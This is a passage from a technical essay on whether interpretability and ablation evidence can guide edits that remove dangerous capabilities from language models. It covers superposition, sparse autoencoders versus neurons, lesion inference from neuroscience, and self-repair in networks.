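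The team measured the local field potential, a voltage that reflects both the signals arriving in an area and the firing of the area's own cells. It weakens but persists when those cells stop firing. The researchers split it into frequency bands and calculated each band's choice probability, where 0.5 again means no relation to the monkey's choice. Before the drug, the choice probability was 0.521 for the 70 to 150 hertz band and 0.526 for the 30 to 70 hertz band. After the drug, it fell to chance (0.501) in the higher band but only to 0.521 in the lower band.

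Silenced cells cannot send signals to other areas, so the lower-band signal must have come from elsewhere and did not depend on the area's own output. Hou and colleagues interpret the higher-band signal as part of the causal route from seeing to deciding. That is plausible, because silencing either area impaired the monkeys. But the higher band closely follows local firing, so its signal would disappear when the firing stopped whether or not the monkey had been using it. The evidence that the lower-band signal is noncausal is therefore stronger than the evidence that the higher-band signal is causal.

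The effects are also small and come from 14 sessions. "Noncausal" applies only to the recorded area, since the researchers acknowledge that feedback from decision areas can help drive a decision. Still, undisturbed recordings could not have distinguished the two signals, which were equally strong and appeared about 101 and 110 milliseconds after the stimulus, a difference too small to be reliable.

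### How a network stores more concepts than it has neurons

Brains and neural networks often represent a concept as a pattern across many neurons instead of with a single dedicated neuron. In such a distributed representation, each neuron takes part in many patterns. In superposition, a network also stores more concepts than it has neurons by representing them as overlapping directions in activation space.

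Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* explains the idea with two neurons that represent five concepts. The pair represents "dog" when the first neuron is at 0.5 and the second at 0, and "apple" when the first is at 1 and the second at 0.5. This saves neurons but risks confusion, because "dog" and "heart" together may look like "apple". The post also describes a small network that Anthropic built to test the theory, which had to represent 400 features with only 30 neurons.

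The overlap is unavoidable because two neurons have room for only two perpendicular directions, and 30 neurons for only 30. The direction for any further concept has to overlap with at least one of the others. The cosine c of the angle between two directions measures their overlap. It is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. Superposition works well when few of the overlapping concepts occur together, as is usually the case with dogs, hearts and apples.

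### What removing one direction does to another signal

Suppose an engineer decides that a direction u, with length 1, stands for a dangerous topic, and removes it from every activation h:

h′ = h − (h·u)u

The subtracted term is the part of h that points along u. *Causal Tongue-Tie* applies this removal, called projection, to a subspace, which can contain several directions.

Now suppose a prompt contains no trace of the dangerous topic, only a harmless concept with direction v, also of length 1, at strength s. Then h = sv. If the cosine between u and v is c, then h·u = sc, and the removal leaves

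h′ = s(v − cu)

A later layer that reads the harmless concept along v now gets

h′·v = s(1 − c²)

The signal therefore keeps 1 − c² of its strength, which is 99% if c is 0.1 and 75% if c is 0.5. The sign of c doesn't matter. If the five concepts in the two-neuron example were spaced evenly around a circle, removing one would leave its two neighbors with 90% of their strength and the two farther concepts with 35%.

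Random directions overlap less in larger models because those models have more dimensions. With 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.016, and removing one weakens the other by roughly 0.02%. An edit to one direction can therefore appear to have almost no side effects on a broad test. But the directions for toxicology and medicine are unlikely to be random relative to each other, so an engineer should look for damage in the subjects closest to the dangerous one.

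Small losses also add up. If an engineer removes k perpendicular directions, each with a cosine of c with the harmless concept, the concept keeps 1 − kc² of its strength. Removing 25 directions with a cosine of 0.1 leaves 75%, the same as removing one direction with a cosine of 0.5.

The formula describes the signal, but behavior may not change in proportion. Suppose a later neuron responds only when its input exceeds 0.8. A harmless signal that falls from 1 to 0.99 still activates it, but one that falls to 0.75 does not, and whatever depended on that neuron is lost completely. If the threshold were 0.7, both signals would still activate the neuron. So even an engineer who knows every cosine has to test whether other behavior stays intact.

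The same formula shows how much of the dangerous signal remains when u is inexact. If u came from a probe and has a cosine of 0.9 with the direction the model uses, 19% of the signal remains. With a cosine of 0.5, 75% remains.

### From neurons to learned features

If networks store concepts in superposition, a single neuron will tend to be polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things, and reading neurons one by one will be confusing. Anthropic (2023) argued that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding, and much of the field turned to sparse autoencoders (SAEs).

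An SAE is a second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. *Methodological disaster zone*, a page at Stanford, explains the intuition: if a model stores features as overlapping directions, the SAE's job is to give each one its own slot. It converts an activation vector x into a much longer list of numbers f, nearly all of them zero, and then tries to rebuild x from that list:

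f = ReLU(W(x − a) + b)

x ≈ a + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Training sets W, a, b and the directions d₁, d₂ and so on. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each direction is a learned feature, and researchers label it by looking at the texts on which its number is large.

SAEs never rebuild an activation exactly, so part of the model's computation ends up in an error term that nobody can interpret. One concept may split into several narrower features, or a narrow feature may absorb cases that belong to a broader one, leaving gaps in the latter. According to the Stanford page, SAEs also do worse than simple baselines on AxBench, a benchmark of interpretability methods.

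Labels can also mislead, so a label is not enough to pick a target for an edit. In May 2026, Anthropic described ten groups of three to five features with similar-looking labels. In each group, only one feature changed the model's answer to a given prompt when researchers steered with it. For a question about the color of a sapphire, for example, three features all seemed to be about blue. The researchers had chosen groups with this property, so the result doesn't show how common the problem is.

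### The case for reading neurons

Several groups argued in 2026 that researchers had given up on neurons too early. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, compared the two units on subject-verb agreement, where a model has to continue "The parents" with "are" and not "is". They searched Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, for the smallest set of units that could do this. Their measure of a circuit's faithfulness is

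(m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(model) − m(nothing))

where m is the model's score for the right verb minus its score for the wrong one. For m(circuit), the researchers fix every unit outside the circuit at its average value, and for m(nothing) they fix all the units. If the intact model scores 5, the circuit 4.8 and nothing 1, faithfulness is 3.8/4, or 95%. About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness, which is as compact as the circuits that the team built from SAE features. Earlier comparisons had favored SAEs partly because they used the MLP's output, in which the contributions of all its neurons are already mixed together.

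In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argues that the field misread its best-known evidence for superposition. In 2019, he and Chris Olah found an image model that seemed to hide a car feature among unrelated dog neurons, but Cammarata now reports that no later part of the model uses that combination. The essay treats each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles" and estimates that, in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. Cammarata calls the audits preliminary and says the percentages depend on how many weak activations one counts and on what qualifies as one job.

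*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, November 2026) reports Goodfire's measurements on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Its MLP neurons are grouped into experts, only a few of which run on each token. Zeroing the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. Given a written description of a neuron, a second model distinguished passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. In another test, the researchers ablated a neuron and replaced its strong activations with values simulated from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair.

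Later that month, Anthropic published *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), which examines what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds to a question about a password-cracking tool and to a question about the author of a Gospel. In both cases it adds the word "John", for John the Ripper and for the apostle, although its triggers alone suggest that it mixes unrelated subjects. Across the paper's samples, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer.

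### Objections to the neuron results

*NeuronScope* (2026) starts from the opposite observation, that many neurons respond to several distinct patterns in text. The John neuron shows how both accounts can be right, since *NeuronScope* sorts the inputs that activate a neuron, while Shone and Dunlap ask what that neuron contributes when it is active.

The sparsity result is less clear. The blog post *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) points out that Goodfire tested one model and left out its shared expert, a group of neurons that runs on every token. With those neurons included, the model had to keep 12% of its active neurons to stay within the same 2.9% rise in error. Across 23 models, larger ones usually needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number per token rose from about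 14,000 to about 286,000. Even if each neuron is readable, an engineer has far more of them to check in the larger models.

Goodfire's researchers chose the weakest activations separately for each input, and a neuron that is weakly active on one input may be essential on another. Their result therefore also doesn't mean that an engineer could delete 92% of the neurons.

Another blogger, testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks which texts Goodfire used and suggests trying jailbreaks, gibberish and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. This may be the most important objection for safety edits, because an edit has to work on such inputs. A neuron could have a different function in a jailbreak that nobody has sampled than it has on ordinary text.

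The case for neurons is good for ordinary text, and because neurons are the model's own parts, reading them leaves no error term. But Tigges and colleagues themselves found that some neurons are polysemantic. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team, which had long aimed to break models down into understandable components, has turned much of its attention to research with nearer-term uses in safety.

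### Readable facts that resist removal

Shone and Dunlap also tested what it takes to make a model get a fact wrong. They usually had to change many neurons, though these neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. So a researcher may be able to interpret every contribution to a fact and still find no single place to remove it.

Simple addition can explain why. Suppose that 40 neurons each add 0.25 to the score of the right answer, for a total of 10, and that the best wrong answer scores 6. Silencing any one neuron lowers the right answer's score to 9.75 and leaves the output unchanged. An engineer would have to silence 17 neurons before the wrong answer won. The remaining 23 would still add to the right answer's score, and a slightly different prompt might bring it back. The companion paper, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026),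 finds that most of the unlearning methods it tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it.

Silencing more neurons also puts more of the model's other knowledge at risk. The John neuron has a clear and consistent function, but deleting it to make a model worse at naming password-cracking tools would also weaken the model's answer about the Gospel.

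## Lesion evidence: what removing one part shows

In an ablation, researchers remove part of a model, such as an attention head, and compare the model's outputs on a set of prompts with and without that part. Neurologists reason in a similar way from brain injuries, and much of the criticism of their reasoning also applies to ablation.

### What to put in the part's place

Every ablation needs a replacement value, because later layers still read the residual stream. Suppose a head adds a number between 8 and 12 to the stream, depending on the prompt, and later layers have learned to treat 10 as neutral. (Real heads add vectors, but the problem is the same.) Setting the number to 0 removes the head's information about the prompt, but it also moves the stream 10 away from neutral, five times as far as the head ever does. Setting the number to 10 removes the same information and keeps the stream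 at neutral.

An average can be just as abnormal. If another head adds 1 for plural subjects and −1 for singular ones, it may never produce the average, 0. A researcher can instead use the head's value on a randomly chosen prompt. That value is normal for the head, but it may indicate a plural subject while the rest of the stream indicates a singular one.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two kinds of damage. Deletion removes information about the current prompt. Spoofing inserts false information, so that later layers treat the prompt as a different one, or as something unlike anything in training. Only deletion shows what the part contributes. To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson search for the constant that does the least damage:

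Δ(a) = average over prompts of L(model with the part set to a, intact model)

The loss L grows as the ablated model's predictions move away from the intact model's. Optimal ablation uses the constant a that makes Δ smallest. Since no constant carries information about the prompt, every choice of a removes the same information, and any damage beyond this minimum comes from spoofing.

Li and Janson compared the methods on GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 12 layers. Their prompts were unfinished sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model completes with "John".

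| Method | Replacement | Optimal ablation's effect as a share of this method's effect (median part) | Agreement with the counterfactual ranking of parts (1 = identical) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zeros | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | The part's average over prompts | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | Its value on a random prompt | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Counterfactual | Its value on a matched prompt with other names | 88.9% | 1 |
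| Optimal | The least harmful constant | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median part, almost nine tenths of the damage from zeroing came from spoofing. Zeroing also ranked the parts differently, so an engineer relying on it could pick the wrong head. Counterfactual ablation comes closest to the optimal method, but it requires a matched prompt for every original prompt. Matched prompts are easy to write when only the names change, but much harder for a behavior as varied as giving dangerous advice.

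The choice of ablation method also affects how large a circuit looks. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports that zeroing everything outside a circuit is so disruptive that the circuit needs more parts to perform well than it does with mean ablation.

### Activations that never occur naturally

An activation can be abnormal even if every number in it is normal on its own. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* with activations that fill a circle. If the circle has radius 1 and is centered at (0, 0), then (1, 0) and (0, 1) lie on its edge. A researcher who takes the first number from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gets (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the center and so outside the circle. The group proves that this can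 happen with almost any shape, and they found abnormal activations in real experiments with three common methods.

An abnormal activation caused by ablation is harmless if later layers ignore what makes it abnormal. But it can activate a hidden pathway, a route through the network that ordinary inputs never use. The ablated model might then fail, or keep working, for reasons unrelated to how it normally produces the behavior.

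Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted such pathways in four language models to test whether researchers could detect them. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt and responded only when an intervention pushed a later layer beyond its usual state. Liu and Chen then altered activations to change the models' answers, for example from "he" to "she", and checked which changes depended on a planted pathway. On the pronoun task, two standard measures of how far an altered activation is from normal ones did worse than chance at identifying the changes that had worked through a planted pathway.

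A better test keeps later neurons within their normal ranges and checks whether the effect persists. The test worked well when the pathway pushed individual neurons out of range, but it was unreliable when only the combination of their values was abnormal.

The problem may be uncommon in practice. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their normal ranges. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did so on a grammar task, but only when Liu and Chen barred the search from using the model's main directions. They swapped and shifted activations rather than zeroing whole parts, so the low figures may not hold for cruder ablations.

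### From a deficit to a function

In the 1950s, surgeons removed parts of the medial temporal lobe, including most of the hippocampus, from both sides of a patient's brain. The patient, known as HM, could no longer form lasting memories of new events, but he could still repeat a short list of digits. This suggests that the missing tissue had helped to form lasting memories. The inference relies on what the psychologist Max Coltheart calls subtractivity, the assumption that damage can remove or impair components of the mind but cannot add new ones.

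HM's case is a single dissociation, in which damage impairs one ability and spares another. Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024), in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, explain the weakness of such evidence using the example of an injured knee. Someone with the injury can walk but not run because running demands more of the same knee, not because they have lost a separate running system.

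To rule out such explanations, Hans-Lukas Teuber proposed in 1955 that researchers look for a double dissociation, in which one patient does well on task I and badly on task II, and another patient, with damage somewhere else, shows the opposite pattern. Davies (2010), in *Double Dissociation*, describes patient KF, who showed the opposite pattern to HM. KF could recall only the first of two digits, yet formed lasting memories normally. According to the leading theory of the time, every lasting memory had to pass through short-term memory. When Elizabeth Warrington first told the psychologist Tim Shallice about KF, he said the case was theoretically impossible. The case became strong evidence for a second route into long-term memory.

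Even opposite patterns of impairment can come from damage to a single system. Suppose performance on task I withstands mild damage but then collapses, while performance on task II declines steadily. A mildly injured patient might score 95 on task I and 70 on task II, and a severely injured patient 10 and 30. The first patient scores higher on task I than on task II, and the second does the reverse. But the second patient is worse at both tasks, so the difference in severity is enough to explain both patterns. Shallice therefore looked for a crossover, in which each patient scores higher than the other on one task.

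Natural injuries also make it hard to tell which damage matters. Seghier and Price point out in *Interpreting and validating complexity and causality in lesion-symptom prognoses* (2023) that strokes follow the blood vessels, so the tissue that causes a symptom usually dies along with tissue that doesn't. Ablation avoids this problem because a researcher can remove exactly one head, but the objections to the inference itself still apply.

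### Objections from connected systems

Farah (1994), in *Neuropsychological inference with an interactive brain*, rejected the assumption that undamaged parts keep working as they did before. That assumption was false for the songbirds, in which damage to Nif disrupted HVC. Similarly, a patient who has lost knowledge of living things need not have lost a separate store of it. Farah still drew inferences from patients, and argued that three well-known deficits, including this one, make more sense without the assumption.

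Young, Hilgetag and Scannell (2000), in *On imputing function to structure from the behavioural effects of brain lesions*, simulated damage to the network of the thalamus and cortex and tracked how the loss of activity spread. They then applied the usual forms of inference to the results, and every one, including double dissociation, readily assigned functions to the wrong structures.

Some lesions partly reverse the effects of others. In the Sprague effect, damage to the visual cortex on one side impairs vision, and later damage to the superior colliculus on the other side partly restores it. Zavaglia, Forkert and colleagues (2016) conclude in *Technical considerations of a game-theoretical approach for lesion symptom mapping* that, strictly speaking, only testing every combination of intact and damaged regions can reveal what each region contributes.

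Plaut (1995), in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, challenged the inference in a different way, using a network that pronounced words by way of their meanings. The network had no separate components for concrete words such as "rope" and abstract words such as "role". Damage to the connections leading from the letters mainly hurt abstract words, and damage to a group of connections that refined the meanings mainly hurt concrete ones. A researcher who knew only these deficits would have inferred separate systems for concrete and abstract words. *Commentary on Thomas* explains that concrete words had more features of meaning, so they made better use of the refining connections and depended less on the route from the letters.

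One could still call those two groups of connections modules, though not modules for kinds of words. Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, treats much of the disagreement with Plaut as a difference in terms. Bullinaria also argues that earlier double dissociations in very small networks arose because single neurons acted as modules. On this account, properly distributed networks produce only single dissociations once researchers control for such effects.

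Malharin and colleagues therefore tried a simpler network, with one set of connections from letters to meanings and another among the meanings. They trained ten versions on 80 words, copied each ten times and deleted random connections to create 100 simulated patients. When only the letter-to-meaning connections were damaged, most patients did worse on abstract words at every level of damage, but some did worse on concrete ones. Damage to the connections among the meanings hurt concrete words almost exclusively.

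The network is small enough that Bullinaria's objection may still apply, and the damage usually impaired both kinds of words to some degree. The variation across patients is also a reason for caution. In *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, Juola and Plunkett (2000) found that apparent double dissociations in a network with a single mechanism were the two tails of a bell curve. A researcher who picks the two most striking cases out of a hundred will find opposite deficits by chance. The same can happen when someone ablates hundreds of heads and reports the two that look most specialized.

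### The defenders' reply

Davies replies that these networks refute a rule that neuropsychologists never relied on. No evidence in science logically entails the theory that explains it. A double dissociation supports separate components when they explain it better than the alternatives do. A network that provides another explanation adds an alternative to consider, but it doesn't make the evidence worthless. KF's memory was a serious problem for the old theory whether or not someone could build an odd network with the same deficit. Chater, who is skeptical of double dissociation as a general principle, also accepts that even a single dissociation can be hard for some models to explain.

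I find this reply convincing for theories of the mind, but it gives less help to someone planning an edit.

According to *From Action to Cognition* (2021), lesion studies have mainly identified functional components of the mind rather than specialized brain areas, and many researchers paid little attention to where the damage was. Davies notes that cognitive neuropsychologists dropped Teuber's requirement that the two patients in a double dissociation have damage in different places. An engineer editing a network needs to know the location, but defenders of inference from lesions are least concerned to defend its conclusions about location.

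### Lesions in a processor with a known design

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried the lesion method on a system that engineers understand completely. They simulated all 3,510 transistors of the MOS 6502, a processor from early home computers and game consoles, and treated three games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) as its behaviors. They disabled one transistor at a time and checked whether each game would still start.

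Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, disabling any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games, and disabling any one of the remaining few hundred stopped only one or two. It would be naive to call a transistor needed only for Donkey Kong a "Donkey Kong transistor", even though it would form a perfect double dissociation with a transistor needed only for Space Invaders.

Jonas and Kording call this reading "grossly misleading". Transistors carry out simple operations, such as steps in adding two numbers, and none specializes in a game. One game may need an operation that the other two don't use while starting, and a fourth game might need it too. The lesion result is correct, since the game does fail without the transistor, but it is a mistake to name a part after the only tested behavior that depends on it.

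A head that looks specific to questions about toxins could similarly perform a general operation that the comparison prompts didn't require, such as copying a rare word from earlier in the text. Jonas and Kording suggest testing a single operation instead of a whole game, for example by making the processor repeat the same calculation. With a language model, a researcher can at least write prompts that require copying a rare word but have nothing to do with toxins.

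### Parts that can stand in for one another

Single lesions can also miss parts that substitute for each other, as they did with the frontal eye field and the superior colliculus. Suppose a model needs only one of two heads to answer a dangerous question. Ablating either head alone leaves the model's score at 100, but ablating both drops it to 0.

A researcher who tests combinations can summarize the results with Shapley values, which come from game theory and were designed to divide a group's earnings fairly among its members. Zavaglia and colleagues give the formula for a part i:

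Shapley value of i = average over all orderings of [v(S and i) − v(S)]

Here S is the set of parts that come before i in an ordering, and v is the system's score when only the parts in the brackets are intact. In the example, whichever head comes first adds 100 and the other adds 0. Each head comes first in half the orderings, so each gets 50.

Now suppose the model needs both heads. Whichever head is added first contributes 0 and the other contributes 100, so each again averages 50. An engineer can stop this behavior by removing either head, but has to remove both in the first case. The engineer can't tell the two cases apart from the Shapley values alone.

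A measure of interaction can distinguish two heads that substitute for each other from two that the model needs together. It is the heads' joint contribution minus what each contributes when the other is missing. If the joint contribution is 100, the interaction is 100 − 100 − 100 = −100 when the heads are substitutes and 100 − 0 − 0 = 100 when the model needs both.

### Multi-site lesions in a small network

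Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, compared single and combined lesions in a 19-neuron network that played Space Invaders. The network scored 337 on average, against 148 for random play. Its weights stayed fixed, so it could not relearn after a lesion.

Removing neurons one at a time suggested that two input neurons mattered most. Removing the output neuron for "no action" had almost no effect. But when the researchers cut individual connections, cutting that neuron's connection to itself did the most damage.

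The wiring explains this:

1. One of the inputs excites the "no action" neuron.
2. The neuron's connection to itself inhibits it and keeps it from winning over the other actions.
3. Without that connection, the neuron becomes overactive, and the player stands still and gets shot.
4. Cutting the exciting input as well restores the score, as in the Sprague effect.
5. Removing the whole neuron cuts both connections at once, so it does little harm.

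Fakhar and Hilgetag estimated Shapley values from 1,000 sampled orderings. The "no action" neuron ranked first, and the input that excites it had a negative value. They also measured how much each single lesion disturbed activity across the network. These measurements matched the single-lesion ranking but not the Shapley ranking, so someone using them as further evidence would have become more confident in a ranking that missed the key neuron.

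The combined lesions clearly revealed more about how the network works. But deleting only the top-ranked neuron would not help an engineer who wanted the network to play badly, because the rest of the network plays just as well without it. The Shapley value averages a neuron's effect over many damaged versions of the network, while an edit applies to only one version.

### Why nobody can test every combination

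Each part can be intact or ablated, so N parts have 2ᴺ combinations. Eight brain regions have 256 combinations and 19 neurons have 524,288. The 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small have about 2 × 10⁴³, too many to test on any computer. Testing every pair of heads takes only 10,296 ablations, but if any one of three heads can sustain a behavior, ablating two of them leaves the behavior intact and the test misses their role.

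Researchers can sample orderings, as Fakhar and Hilgetag did, or predict the missing results. Zavaglia and colleagues had data from 148 stroke patients, with at most 77 patterns of damage per hemisphere, and trained a statistical model to predict the results for the rest of the 256 combinations. Both methods can estimate a part's average contribution, but neither is guaranteed to find every set of parts that can produce the behavior.

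Combined ablations also make the replacement problem worse. In a random ordering, half the parts are missing on average, and a language model with half its heads zeroed is probably too disrupted for us to learn much about the intact model from it.

### What an ablation supports

A well-run ablation is good evidence for claim 1, that the part affects the behavior on the tested inputs. The evidence is stronger if the effect appears with several replacement values, because different values are unlikely to spoof later layers in the same way. A null result is weaker evidence against the claim, because other parts may have compensated.

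For claim 2, the best replacement value is the one that the edit will make permanent. Optimal ablation better measures what a head contributes, but an engineer who plans to delete the head should test by zeroing it, because the same spoofing will occur in the edited model. The result still applies only to the tested prompts.

Ablation does not establish that the capability is gone (claim 3). Disabling one transistor stopped Donkey Kong from starting, but the game's instructions were still in memory, and a repaired processor could have run them.

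We can test some of claim 4 in the same way, by running unrelated tasks while the part is ablated. Some of those tasks should be ones that might share an operation with the dangerous behavior, since three games were too few to reveal what a transistor does. A temporary ablation can't show whether an edit would last.

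## Compensation after damage in brains and in networks

After a network loses a part, a behavior can persist through self-repair or return through relearning. In self-repair, later parts receive a changed input and produce a changed output within the same run, without any change to the weights. In relearning, further training changes the weights until the remaining parts can produce the behavior again. Suppose a model answers 90% of a set of questions correctly, and an engineer deletes an attention head that seems to supply most of the answers. If the score falls only to 70%, self-repair may be the reason, and running the model more times will not change the score. If the score falls to 5% and rises to 85% after the next round of training, the model has relearned the behavior.

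In brains, cells respond to a changed input at once and their connections also change over hours and weeks, so the two effects are harder to separate than in artificial networks. This is partly why nobody could say how monkeys compensated within a session for the loss of LIP.

### Different structures that can do the same job

Biologists call it degeneracy when different structures can do the same job, as distinct from simple redundancy, where a part has a spare copy. Degenerate parts usually have other jobs as well, and may do the shared job less well or only after a delay.

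*Using perturbations to identify the brain circuits underlying active vision* describes an example of compensation in monkeys. Monkeys that lose part of their primary visual cortex can't at first detect spots of light in the matching part of the visual field. A month or two later they can see the spots again and look at them, although the cortex has not grown back. Mohler and Wurtz found that the superior colliculus contributes heavily to this recovery. Damage to the colliculus alone did not impair detection, but damage to both structures left the monkeys completely blind wherever the affected parts of the visual field overlapped.

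So a monkey can do without the colliculus only if its visual cortex is intact. The timing of the test also matters, because an experimenter looking the day after the cortical damage would have found no sign that another structure could take over.

### A second lesion that restores vision

The colliculus is also involved in the Sprague effect, in which a second lesion partly undoes the harm of a first. The anatomist James Sprague discovered the effect in cats in the 1960s and described it in a memoir. When he removed all the visual cortex on one side of the brain, the cats permanently stopped turning toward things on the opposite side. He then removed the colliculus on the other side, and the cats began to turn toward things in the blind half of their visual field again. Cutting the bundle of fibers between the two colliculi had the same effect.

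The explanation is an imbalance between excitation and inhibition. Visual cortex excites the colliculus on its own side, while other fibers constantly inhibit it. Suppose the colliculus receives 10 from the cortex, 2 from the eye and −6 from the inhibitory fibers (the numbers are made up), and works only when the total is above zero. The total is normally 6. Removing the cortex lowers it to −4, so the colliculus stops responding even though it is undamaged. If a second lesion then removes the inhibition, the total rises to 2 and the colliculus works again, though more weakly than before the first lesion.

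Sprague first thought that the two colliculi inhibited each other. Later experiments with Wallace and Rosenquist traced the inhibition to the substantia nigra, another midbrain structure, whose fibers pass through the bundle. The deciding evidence, cited in *Seeing without a Scene*, is that disabling the cells of the opposite colliculus with a toxin that spares the passing fibers does not restore orienting. Removing the colliculus had restored orienting because it cut those fibers. A lesion that restores a behavior can therefore mislead a researcher about which cells were responsible.

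*Restoration of visual orienting into a cortically blind hemifield* also reports results that don't fit this account neatly. Cooling only the upper layers of the opposite colliculus restored orienting in one cat, and cooling an area of visual cortex in the opposite hemisphere restored it almost completely in two others. The cold may have reached the passing fibers, or the inhibition may depend on more than one structure.

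Cats can also recover the same vision by training. In *Interhemispheric visual competition after multisensory reversal of hemianopia*, Dakos, Walker and colleagues (2019) studied three cats that had been blind on one side for two and a half to three months after a cortical lesion. Every day the researchers presented 50 flashes on the blind side, each with a sound from the same place. After seven weeks the cats responded to lights alone throughout that side. When equal lights appeared on both sides at once, two of the three cats preferred the formerly blind side. The inhibitory fibers were still intact, so training must have offset the inhibition in some other way. Someone who saw only the recovered cats could not tell whether a second lesion or training had restored their vision.

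### Song that returns without its old activity

A recovered behavior can come from different activity than the activity that produced it before. Researchers injected adult zebra finches with a virus that made the inhibitory neurons of HVC produce part of the tetanus toxin, which permanently stops them from passing on signals. Within about ten days, the birds' songs no longer resembled the originals, and they were still badly degraded a month after the injection. The songs began to return after 40 to 70 days, and by about day 70 they were very similar to the originals.

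The birds' neural activity did not fully recover along with their songs. In recordings made in the dark more than two months after the injection, HVC neurons fired less than in untreated birds, and neurons in RA, the area that HVC drives, fired more. Some other measures had recovered, including how closely HVC firing was synchronized with slow waves of electrical activity. The researchers recorded single neurons while the birds were resting because degraded songs vary too much to compare. Activity during singing may therefore have been closer to normal than these recordings suggest.

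Three other birds first lost LMAN, an area that young finches need to learn their song. Their songs degraded and recovered in much the same way, so the adults were not repeating the process by which they had learned to sing. The researchers suspect that HVC partly rebalanced itself. A trained model can't rebalance itself this way, but one that regains a behavior through further training could also produce it differently. The engineer's original map would then be a poor guide to a second edit.

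### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

Researchers first noticed self-repair in language models while studying how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as the one about Mary and John. Wang and colleagues had found several name-mover heads, which copy the right name to the end of the sentence. When they ablated these heads, heads in later layers that had contributed little began to copy the name. They called these later heads backup name movers. Other heads, the negative name movers, normally lower the right name's score, and they lowered it less after the ablation.

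Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout caused this self-repair. Dropout switches off random parts of a network at each training step, so the network learns not to depend on any one of them. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the general explanation.

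They used 1,209 prompts that are completed by a fact, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". For each prompt, they ablated one layer's attention or MLP output at a time, replacing it with its values from 15 other prompts. They measured two effects on the score of the model's preferred answer. The direct effect is what the layer itself adds to that score. The total effect is how much the score changes when the layer is ablated and everything after it is recomputed.

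For most prompts and layers, the total effect of ablating a layer was smaller than the direct effect. It should have been at least as large, because an ablation removes the layer's own contribution and also deprives later layers of its output. In one example, ablating the attention part of layer 18 made the attention part of layer 20 contribute much more. Late MLP layers, which usually lower the score of the leading answer, also lowered it less. These reactions were strongest in the middle layers, where they made up for about 70% of the lost score.

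A model's ability to compensate for ablated layers is odd, since nobody ablates them in normal use. McGrath and colleagues suggest that training sometimes damages parts of a network by accident, which would favor robustness, but they describe this as conjecture.

### Partial and noisy repair

McGrath and colleagues had removed whole layers and used one kind of prompt. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single heads on ordinary text, using a million tokens for most of their models. They defined self-repair as

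repair = change in the right token's score − change in the head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the score and ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, the repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

In several model families, ablating many of the later-layer heads triggered some self-repair, but on average it did not restore the full effect. The amount of repair varied enormously from token to token and sometimes exceeded the head's original contribution, so that the model predicted the text better without the head. For some heads, the direct effect barely predicted the effect of ablation. Rushing and Nanda identified two mechanisms and concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single explanation.

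The first is normalization. Before the model computes its final scores, it divides the residual stream by a number S that grows with the stream's length. Ablating a helpful head usually shortens the stream, so S falls to a smaller value S′ and everything left in the stream counts for more. If no other part of the network can react, the change in score is

(S/S′ − 1) × original score + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct effect

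If the original score is 10, the head contributed 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02, the score changes by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31, so the 2% rescaling offsets 0.19 of the 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they offer this only as a rough guide.

The second mechanism is anti-erasure. Suppose a head adds 1 to the right token's score, and a later neuron responds to the head's output by subtracting 0.7. If the head is ablated, the neuron no longer subtracts, so the score falls by only 0.3. A few neurons often accounted for much of this repair, but which neurons did so varied by prompt. In one small model, no neuron was among the ten that contributed most to the repair on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

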